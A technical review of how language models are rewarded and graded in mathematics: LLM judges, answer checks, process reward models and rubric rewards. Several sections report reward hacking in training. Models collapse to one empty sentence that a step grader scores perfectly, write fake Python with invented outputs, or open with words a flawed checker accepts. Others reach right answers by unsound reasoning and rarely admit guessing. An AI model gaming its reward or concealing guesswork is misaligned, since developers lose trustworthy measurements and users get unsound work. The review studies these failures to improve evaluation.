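Training with a judge's verdict as the reward pushes up the observed pass rate. If s stays fixed, differentiating the formula gives the direction of the push:

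∇(pass rate) = (s − f)·∇p + (1 − p)·∇f.

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The first term comes from solving more problems, and the second from making wrong solutions more acceptable to the judge. (If s can change as well, there is a third term, p·∇s, for presenting right solutions more acceptably, which does no harm to accuracy.)

With DeepSeek-V3's rates, an extra point of accuracy adds 0.48 points to the pass rate. An extra point of f, the share of wrong solutions that the judge passes, adds 0.97 points if the model is right 3% of the time, but only 0.10 points if it is right 90% of the time. The two gains are equal at an accuracy of 52%. Below that, making wrong solutions more persuasive raises the pass rate more, point for point, than improving accuracy does. The effect is twice as large on problems that the model almost never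 solves, which are also the problems on which judges are least reliable.

As training goes on, f rises and lowers s − f, so a right solution has less of a reward advantage over a wrong one. If f reaches s, solving the problem earns no extra reward.

How far each quantity moves also depends on how easily the model can change it. Learning to write in the style of a careful proof is surely easier than learning to find one, so ∇f is probably large for a judge that reads the derivation. The model has much less scope to change f when the check reads only the final answer, because polishing the argument can't correct a wrong number. For that check, s − f is above 0.9.

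A rising score during training is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose DeepSeek-V3's pass rate for a model with 60% accuracy goes up by 5 points. The model's accuracy may have risen by 10 points, or f may have risen by 12 or 13 points while the model got no better at mathematics.

In an early demonstration with human graders, Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing to people, which means f rose.

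### A model trained on step scores

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in mathematics in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 2024 AIME problems. The reward came entirely from a process reward model (PRM) and did not depend on the final answer. They tracked accuracy separately.

With the first PRM, Skywork-1.5B, the reward was the score of the last step, which estimates the chance that the solution succeeds. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. In this regime, the formula puts nearly all the weight on looking right, although it assumes a pass or a fail and a PRM gives graded scores.

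To see what the model had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to 2025 AIME problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average reward on these problems had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on the wording.

The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it shouldn't count as better mathematics, because accuracy had barely changed. Most of it must come from content that the PRM scores highly but that still leads to wrong answers. The 43% is also approximate, because the comparison doesn't include rephrased solutions from the untrained model. If rephrasing lowers the reward for those too, less of the loss is due to training. In a separate test with a larger version of the same PRM, rephrasing lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, so the correction would probably be small.

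The second PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score that any step received. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The model being trained had stopped attempting the problems and answered every one with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A response with no mathematics has no wrong step, so its lowest score is high.

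The experiment had no control run that rewarded the same model for right answers. This matters for the first result because AIME problems may be too hard for a model of this size. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, about 72% of groups of 16 attempts contain no right answer, and an answer check gives no training signal for those groups. Accuracy might therefore have stayed low under any reward. But an answer check would have kept the reward low too, so the developer would have known that training wasn't working.

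Gupta and Joshi cite a result from Agrawal, Liu and Huang that difficulty can't explain. Agrawal, Liu and Huang also used a PRM's score as the reward for a 1.5B model, but their problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that the model could mostly solve. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 31%. At 71% accuracy the weight on f is only 0.29, so a small weight doesn't protect the model when wrong solutions can easily score well.

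### When the errors are random

Much of the theory on imperfect rewards reaches a more comfortable conclusion. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled training with a checker whose mistakes are random, so that s and f depend only on whether a solution is right. A right solution then earns s on average and a wrong one f. After the usual comparison within a group, right solutions are ahead by (s − f)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of the model, accuracy changes at the rate

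η · (s − f)/σ · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate.

Everything except s − f is positive, so the sign of s − f decides whether accuracy rises or falls. If it is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%, however noisy the checker. If it is zero, accuracy has no systematic trend. If it is negative, as with the yes-or-no judge above, accuracy falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate" because noise changes how long training takes but not where it ends.

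They estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps when s − f = 0.5. That is about right for a model with 50% accuracy, but their equation implies a much greater slowdown on hard problems. At 3% accuracy, with DeepSeek-V3's rates, learning is about six times slower than with a perfect checker, because false passes outnumber true ones by about 15 to 1. This inflates σ and leaves the few right solutions with a small advantage.

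Experiments with artificial noise are broadly consistent with this. Rad's team flipped some of the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code. The model's accuracy rose when s − f was positive and fell when it was negative. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, so s − f was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with clean rewards.

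In practice, training stops at some point, so slower learning means a lower final score. In Rad's experiments, with s − f at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. If only s − f mattered, the two noisy runs should have learned equally fast, so false passes seem to do extra damage. Some models are also more sensitive to noise than the theory predicts. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when Lv's team flipped 30% of the rewards, even though s − f was still 0.4.

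### When the model can learn to cause the error

Random noise leaves f constant, so ∇f is zero and the second term of the gradient drops out. A real judge's mistakes depend on the text it grades, so the term remains. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two cases by building known flaws into an otherwise perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the true answer was always available, they could track the real accuracy and the false pass rate throughout training.

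Random errors in the checker delayed learning but had little effect on final performance, as Rad's theory predicts. A flaw that rejected right answers written in a common mathematical format had the same effect. The models first learned to avoid the format, then learned the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker rejected every right answer written in English, the models learned to answer in Chinese.

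False passes did far more harm when the models could learn to cause them. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Its false pass rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and from then on almost every attempt earned the reward. Because the reward no longer distinguished good attempts from bad ones, accuracy levelled off below what clean training achieved.

Two other checkers each accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output. For the sum above, which equals 79.637, it gave −33.0534.

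Both words earn the same reward but come with different behaviour, so the false pass rate by itself doesn't predict the damage. A model can open politely and still work through the problem correctly, but imaginary code replaces that working. Egashira and colleagues also found that the rate at the start of training is a poor guide, since training can collapse completely even when that rate is very low. In one comparison, a checker whose false passes were lopsided around the right answer caused a collapse, while a symmetric one with more errors caused only a plateau. The lopsided errors probably pulled the model's answers away from the true value.

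These flaws are artificial, but LLM judges have natural ones that work the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a run whose judge tended to accept stock openings, in which 94% of the model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". Li, Wu and Liu ran the same setup ten times on competition mathematics. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs that the judge accepted, and the other five didn't, which makes the failure hard to predict from a single trial. In both studies, the models found these tricks without being instructed to look for them.

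More accurate judges do help. In another study from the survey, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The tasks are too different for these thresholds to apply exactly to proofs, but GPT-5.2 Pro's 82% agreement with experts on university proofs is a reason for caution about training on a judge's verdicts there.

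The false fails of rule-based answer checks affect training too. On real problems, one set of models averaged 51.8% when trained with an ordinary rule-based check and 54.5% after the researchers repaired its false fails. That loss of under three points is real but mild compared with a collapse. False fails push a model to present its right answers differently, whereas rewarding wrong answers through false passes can train it to stop producing right ones.

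Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and those models can improve even when the rewards contain no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29 from correct ones. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The model may already have seen the test, since it could reconstruct the rest of a problem from the first 60% of its text for 55% of the problems. A higher score on an old benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a judge's verdicts were a good reward.

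The false pass rate on the model's own solutions is better evidence, and Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring it at the start and end of training. When the answers are known, this takes almost no extra work: the developer runs the answer check on solutions the judge has already marked and calculates what share of the wrong ones the judge passed. Egashira's team also tried switching to a perfect checker at intervals during training. Using it every tenth step meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step.

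## What does checking only the answer miss?

An answer check rewards every right answer equally, whether the model derived it, guessed it or remembered it. This matters more when right answers often come with unsound reasoning. The most detailed count of such cases is for a small model trained on answers alone.

### Six routes to an undeserved right answer

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base by rewarding it only for correct answers. They collected 680 of its solutions, four to each of 170 competition-style problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four people with training in advanced mathematics then read the solutions, revised the list and categorized the unsound solutions.

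| Kind of flaw | Example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, when it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Getting lost, then writing the right answer without deriving it | 21 |
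| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, when it is | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

In one problem, a point went through six rounds of the same three moves (reflect in the x-axis, move up 2, reflect in the y-axis), and the model had to find where it started. The model counted each move as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It still got the right starting point, because any two rounds bring a point back to where it was. If the problem had used five rounds, the same mistake would have given a wrong answer.

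Human labellers in the study judged the reasoning unsound in 152 (38%) of this model's 403 right answers. Not all of these flaws are serious. A teacher might take off one mark for an unchecked division and nothing for a slip that can't affect the answer. But 64 of the 131 solutions in the table have coincidences, overgeneralisation or miracle steps, and in these the central argument is invalid or missing.

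The researchers suspected that miracle steps come from memory, so they made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the solutions with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This is only weak evidence of recall. With 21 miracle-step solutions, the difference is about twice its standard error, and a small or natural-looking answer would probably be among the 64 even if the model had never seen the problem.

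Larger models make the same mistakes. The researchers picked 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose the problems to provoke unsound solutions, so these rates are a poor guide to how often such solutions occur on ordinary problems. o4-mini also tended to skip steps, which made its reasoning hard to assess.

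One of the 32 problems asks how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab.

The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is never smaller than the right, with equality only when a = 1/2 and b = 1, so there is only one pair. Claude found it by trial, failed to find another and answered "one". The answer is right, but the solution doesn't prove that there is no second pair.

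### Why many attempts magnify the problem

Researchers often give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts is right, averaged over the problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, pass@N for that problem is 1 − (1 − q)^N. A model that can't solve a problem but reaches the right answer by luck once in 200 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.5% and a pass@1024 of 99%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random in that range gives an expected pass@1024 of 64%.

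Verified pass@N counts an attempt only if its answer is correct and its reasoning is sound. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the answer-trained model's standard score kept rising with more attempts, while its verified score began to level off near 64 attempts. Its verified pass@1024 was 26.7%, which is 31.2 points below its standard score of about 58%. Guessing random numbers would get a higher standard score than that with the same number of attempts.

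There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them. The researchers tested it on 859 solutions with right answers that people had also judged, taken from this model and the rubric-trained model described below. It caught 295 of the 304 unsound solutions but also rejected 93 of the 555 sound ones. Judges of university proofs missed far more unsound work. Gemini may have caught more because its prompt described the six kinds of flaw to look for.

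More attempts also give the judge more chances to pass an unsound solution. If a model produces 100 solutions to a problem that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, and the judge has an independent 3% chance of passing each one, there is a 95% chance that it passes at least one. A verified pass@1024 therefore still overstates how many problems a model can solve soundly, though by less than the standard score does.

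### Rewarding the reasoning instead

As a remedy, the study replaced the answer check with rubrics. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric meant to suit any valid method, and used it to mark sample solutions. The researchers trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to reproduce these marks, then used that copy's marks as the reward. They kept the rest of the training the same.

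Rewarding the reasoning raised verified pass@1024 on AIME 2024, which counts only right answers reached by sound reasoning, from 26.7% to 62.6%. The gap between the standard and verified scores narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points, so the standard score also rose, from about 58% to 84%.

Human labels suggest that the rubric-trained model did not simply learn to write unsound solutions that Gemini would pass. This could have happened because Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the training examples and verified the results. Among solutions that humans judged unsound, Gemini passed 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the answer-trained one.

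But the same labels show a more modest improvement. With four attempts per problem, the rubrics raised the number of right answers with sound reasoning from 251 to 304, while the number with unsound reasoning barely changed, going from 152 to 153. The unsound share of right answers therefore fell only from 38% to 33%.

The researchers also report that miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Gemini made that count, which leaves out unsound solutions that earned full marks on the rubric, on the grounds that the reward couldn't have corrected them. This omission favours the rubric method, because a model trained on rubric marks could learn to write such solutions. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. The model was writing longer solutions with more checks, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

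### How large is the gap elsewhere?

In the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues took competition problems written in 2025, kept the solutions with right answers and had olympiad markers judge the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar accuracy on the answers. Requiring a correct proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found a wider gap between right answers and sound solutions in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. Mathematics graduate students checked solutions to 146 competition problems in three rounds of review. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but only 58 solutions were sound (39.7%). On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were right and none had sound reasoning. Guo and colleagues also warn that 57.7% of their sample from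 OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset, contains flawed reasoning, but their results table gives 57.7% as the *sound* share of the right answers, which would make 42.3% flawed.

The most striking figures come from INEQMATH, a set of 200 new inequality problems by olympiad medallists. Each problem asks for either the best constant in an inequality or the right relation between two expressions. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used one judge to check the answer and four to look for particular flaws: arguing from a few examples, skipping steps, rounding where the problem needs exact values, and miscalculating. When solutions had to pass all five judges instead of just the answer check, Grok 3 mini's score fell from 71.5% to 6.0%, and o1's from 62.5% to 8.0%.

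Sheng's team also tried a single judge with all the criteria in one prompt, and it agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. The five narrow judges did much better, averaging an F1-score of 0.93, though the one for calculations matched the human labels only 71% of the time. Sheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the judges' smaller, clearer tasks. Another likely reason is that any one of the five judges can fail a solution, so the solution's good parts can't offset a flaw, as they often do in a single overall verdict.

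The same rule makes the system strict. On average, 85% of solutions failed the test for skipped steps, so Grok 3 mini's 6.0% reflects incomplete write-ups as well as invalid arguments. The olympiad markers, whose guidelines allowed some omissions, found much smaller gaps. The models and problems also differed, but much of the difference is probably due to how fully a solution had to spell out its steps.

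In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 154 responses with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false claim. Missing justifications did not count as errors. The lead author had to settle the label in 16 of those 24 cases, so the figure is uncertain.

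Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts such as guessing an answer and checking that it fits. A panel of language models judged 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and HLE problems. It found shortcuts behind 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 44.1% of those by the much older GPT-4.1. Shortcuts were also more common on harder problems: the panel flagged 2.2% of solutions for easy problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for HLE problems.

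Ren and colleagues' figures could be too high as easily as too low. They call them lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified, but the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean. With those error rates, the panel overcounts whenever the true share of solutions with shortcuts is below about 30%, and GPT-5.5's 21% would correspond to a true share of about 9%. The rates may not carry over exactly, since the experts' sample contained an unusually large number of suspicious solutions.

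Some of these shortcuts are also good mathematics. One problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves the answer. Whether to fail this solution depends on whether the grader is checking that the answer is justified or testing the model for a particular skill.

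### A right answer can mislead the judge

A developer could add a judge to catch solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, but these are the ones judges find hardest. Yeadon's team had eight models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the known answer. When the models had the answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. For solutions with a right answer but an error in the reasoning, the share changed by −8 points, with a 95% interval from −20 to +3. The known answer helped the judges compare final answers, but there was no sign that it helped them check the reasoning.

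In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to school and competition problems but left the answers intact. Claude Fable 5, the best of nine judges, recognised 83.4% of these solutions as flawed, and GPT-5 recognised 51.6%. Both did far better when the answer and the reasoning were both good or both bad. When the researchers replaced open models' internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one, many verdicts flipped, so the answer was influencing the judgement.

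Some of the flaws were mild, such as a deleted step that a reader could easily fill in. People caught 74.5% of all flaws in an easier set of problems, but did little better than chance on deleted steps. Part of the judges' apparent leniency may therefore reflect a reasonable view of how much detail a solution needs.

### Does a wrong method rarely hit the right number?

People usually defend answer checking by arguing that a wrong method is unlikely to produce the right answer when there are many possible answers. A wrong method that gave a random whole number from 0 to 999 would be right about once in a thousand attempts.

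In Guo's data, 88 of the 146 solutions were unsound, and 59 of those (67%) had the right answer. On problems from the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad, 24 of the 31 unsound solutions did. Flawed solutions clearly don't produce random answers. Many contain most of a correct argument, and others guess a value that problem-setters tend to favour, such as the one obtained when all the variables are equal. In the Miracle Steps study, only 22 of the 131 unsound solutions in the table were numerical coincidences, which would be rarer if there were more possible answers.

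Still, how much an answer check misses can depend on the form of the answer. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 42% of solutions to HLE mathematics problems but only 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics test whose answers are mostly formulas. They treat this as suggestive, since the subjects differ too. A question can also discard information that would reveal a mistake. Suppose the correct probability is 7/22, but the problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator. A model that wrongly gets 9/20 will also answer 29. Asking for the fraction would catch the mistake.

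### Can training on answers improve the reasoning?

A more interesting defence is that training on answers improves reasoning even though the reward never looks at it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a proof. Let c be the share of a model's solutions with correct reasoning. Let α be the share of those that reach the right answer, and β the corresponding share for solutions with flawed reasoning. After the usual comparison within a group of attempts, the average advantages are

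correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training on average makes correct reasoning more likely and flawed reasoning less likely.

In Guo's data, c is 0.40, α is 1 and β is 0.67, so the assumption holds. If all 146 solutions were attempts at the same problem, sound ones would have an average advantage of +0.50 and unsound ones −0.33. The unsound average combines 29 solutions with wrong answers, which get −2.01 each, and 59 with right answers, which get +0.50 each, the same as a sound solution. Training therefore discourages flawed reasoning only when it leads to a wrong answer, and otherwise reinforces it. As wrong answers become rarer, β rises towards α and training favours sound reasoning less and less.

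After 180 steps of training by Wen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. They acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed reasoning that happens to give right answers.

Their main evidence still supports answer-based training. Earlier work had found that an untrained model catches up with its trained version on pass@K (the same measure as pass@N) when both get enough attempts. This suggested that training only makes a model produce solutions it could already find more frequently. Wen's team introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct. On this measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The untrained model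 had been catching up on pass@K partly by reaching right answers through bad reasoning.

The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third that included many physics problems. The judge was a small model with 8 billion parameters, and its false passes have a greater effect when K is large. The researchers had it check each solution several times, and the trained model still scored well when every check had to pass.

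These results are compatible with the Miracle Steps study. Wen and colleagues found that answer-based training improved reasoning compared with no such training, while the Miracle Steps study found that rubric-based training improved reasoning more than answer-based training did.

### When the gap matters

The gap matters least to someone who only needs the answer or a rough idea of which models solve more problems. Ren's figures for the six models with the most right answers show what happens to their ranking when shortcuts no longer count.

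| Model | Right answers | Right answers without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% |

GPT-5.5 drops from first to third and Gemini rises from fifth to second. The order from sixth to eleventh place stays the same, and the rank correlation across all eleven models is 0.92. An answer check is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, provided the problems are new enough that the models can't have memorised the answers. It is much less reliable for choosing between models a few points apart.

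Checking only the answer is a poor guide to whether a model can write proofs, as the difference between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. Someone who wants a proof can't use a correct conclusion reached by an invalid argument.

The gap also matters when people use the written reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer. Models rarely state that they are guessing. Among more than 1,700 incorrect proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those. Ren's team made models more candid by forbidding shortcuts and letting them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, models declined 22.5% of the problems, and the share answered correctly fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share answered correctly without a shortcut fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost correct answers were ones the models hadn't properly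 derived.

In teaching, a right answer can hide a misconception that will cause mistakes on the next problem. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) found that AI tutors tend to judge reasoning to be correct when the answer is correct. On a set of competition solutions written by models, Gemini 3 Flash detected 93.5% of reasoning errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. Misconceptions behind right answers are also uncommon. At their natural rate of 1.6%, even the best model would raise about 4.3 false alarms for each one it caught. It is easier to choose numbers for which known mistakes give wrong answers. To test whether a pupil cancels digits, for example, a teacher can use 26/64 instead of 16/64, where cancelling the 6s happens to give the right answer.

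## How well does grading each step work?

Grading every step should catch the unsound solutions that an answer check passes. The grader is usually a process reward model (PRM), which learns from examples of good and bad steps. These examples are hard to collect, because a known final answer doesn't show which steps were right.

### Where step labels come from

The most direct method is to have people grade the steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used human labellers to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral in a GPT-4 model's solutions to competition problems. Labellers normally stopped at the first negative step. They knew the final answer but didn't see a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards its method. Most of the solutions had wrong answers but high scores from the current process reward model (PRM), so each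 of these contained a mistake that the PRM had missed. OpenAI released the dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a cheaper method that needs only the known final answer. A program cuts the solution off after the step being graded, and a language model called the completer finishes it several times. The step's label is the share of completions that reach the known answer. If 5 out of 8 do, the label is 0.625.

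A wrong step can get that label too. Suppose a question asks for the total price of three £2 pens and a £4 notebook, and a solution begins "The pens cost £5." The completer might correct the mistake in five of eight completions and answer £10, but answer £9 in the other three. The wrong step would then get a label of 0.625. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is also a wrong step, but it gives the correct value, 1/4, so every completion that kept this result would be right and the label would be 1.

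A sound step can get a low label if the completer is too weak to finish the solution. In the four-number maximisation problem, a solution might start with the right weighted inequality, but a completer that is poor at inequalities might fail to finish it in all eight attempts. The correct first step would then get a label of 0.

The label estimates q, the chance that this completer reaches the right answer from this point. That chance depends on the completer as well as the step. With eight completions the estimate is also rough, and a label of 0.625 has a standard error of 0.17. Developers often convert the estimate to right or wrong. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) got the best results by calling a step right if any of the eight completions succeeded. But if q is 10%, all eight fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸),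 so the step is labelled wrong 43% of the time and right 57% of the time, whether it is a sound step that is hard to finish from or a false one that is hard to recover from.

Sampling completions for every step also takes a lot of computing. A method called OmegaPRM reduces this by using a binary search to find the first wrong step, so a 16-step solution with a wrong answer needs 4 tests instead of 16. The search relies on completions no longer succeeding after the first error, which isn't true when the completer can fix a slip like the one about the pens.

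The remaining method is to have a language model write a critique of each step. The model's verdicts can serve as training labels for a PRM, or the model can be the grader itself. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model used as the grader often scores a step by how much more probability it gives to "yes" than to "no" after writing its critique.

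Zhang and colleagues compared the three sources of labels by training PRMs on each and testing them on ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark in which the grader has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there isn't one. The score is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them, so a grader can't do well by passing or failing everything.

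| Source of labels | Training samples | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language-model critic | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best average with less than a third of the data. Completion labels did best on the easy problems, where the completer can usually finish a sound solution, so a failure is evidence of an error. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on completions accepted only 54.4% of flawless solutions, while the one trained on critiques accepted 95.4%. This may be because many sound steps in the completion data were marked as errors when the completer couldn't finish the solution from them. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, an older set of completion labels, had the opposite problem.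 It accepted 95.0% of the flawless solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors.

*SCAN* (2025) also notes that completion labels are noisy, and proposes training methods that tolerate the noise. Zhang and colleagues instead kept only the solutions where the completions and the critic agreed on where the error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, and the resulting PRM did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the critic's labels.

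### Combining the step scores

To choose between solutions or reward one, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into a single number. The table shows four common ways to do this, applied to three invented solutions.

| Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| The same, with four restatements scoring 0.95 added before the last step | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
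| Twelve steps, each scoring 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.90 |

Using the last score rewards a solution for ending well and ignores the doubtful third step, unless the PRM lowers its later scores because of it. Using the minimum score rewards a solution for having no bad step, so it also rewards solutions that attempt nothing. This is how the model in Tiwari and colleagues' training run got full reward for one empty sentence.

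Multiplying the step scores gives the probability that every step is right, provided each score is the probability that its step is right given that the earlier ones are. The product penalises length, so a solution with twelve good steps scores 0.28, barely above the four-step solution that probably contains an error.

The mean lets good steps make up for a bad one, so padding can raise it. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, give the exact condition. If a solution has k steps with average score r, adding m steps with average score r′ changes the mean by

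m/(k + m) · (r′ − r).

In the table, that is 4/8 × (0.95 − 0.75), or 0.10. Padding therefore raises a solution's average whenever the added steps score above it.

In Lightman and colleagues' tests, the choice between product and minimum hardly mattered: choosing solutions by the product gave right answers to 78.2% of problems, compared with 77.6% for the minimum. The choice matters more for PRMs trained on completion labels, because their scores already estimate the chance that the whole solution will succeed. If such a PRM gives 0.6 at each of ten steps, the product is 0.006, even though the estimated chance of success is 0.6. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for these PRMs, while the product or minimum worked best for PRMs trained on labels from people or a critic.

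### The early comparisons with answer checking

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published an early comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems in two ways. One version learned to reproduce human-written solutions, which taught it every step. The other learned from those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and either a majority vote or a trained grader chose which to submit.

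| What the model learned from | What chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Grader trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Grader trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Grader trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

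Training on grades for each step barely changed the final answers, but it did much to improve the reasoning behind correct answers. In one example, the model trained on final answers correctly found that a man who uses 6 face masks a day needs 12 for two days, but the reason it gave was that "there are 2 days in a day".

The figures for reasoning are noisy because raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and rise to 31.7% if one rater was enough.

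The last two rows are also surprisingly close. The grader trained on answers removed most of the faulty reasoning without being trained on any step labels. Its verdicts on individual steps matched people's labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to problems where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The grader trained on step labels started as a copy of the other grader and may have had too little data, with only 1,560 labelled solutions.

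Six months later, with far more step labels and harder problems, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for PRMs. They generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the PRM's top choice was right on 78.2% of them. On 234 questions from newly released school exams and competitions, the PRM's choice from 100 solutions was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

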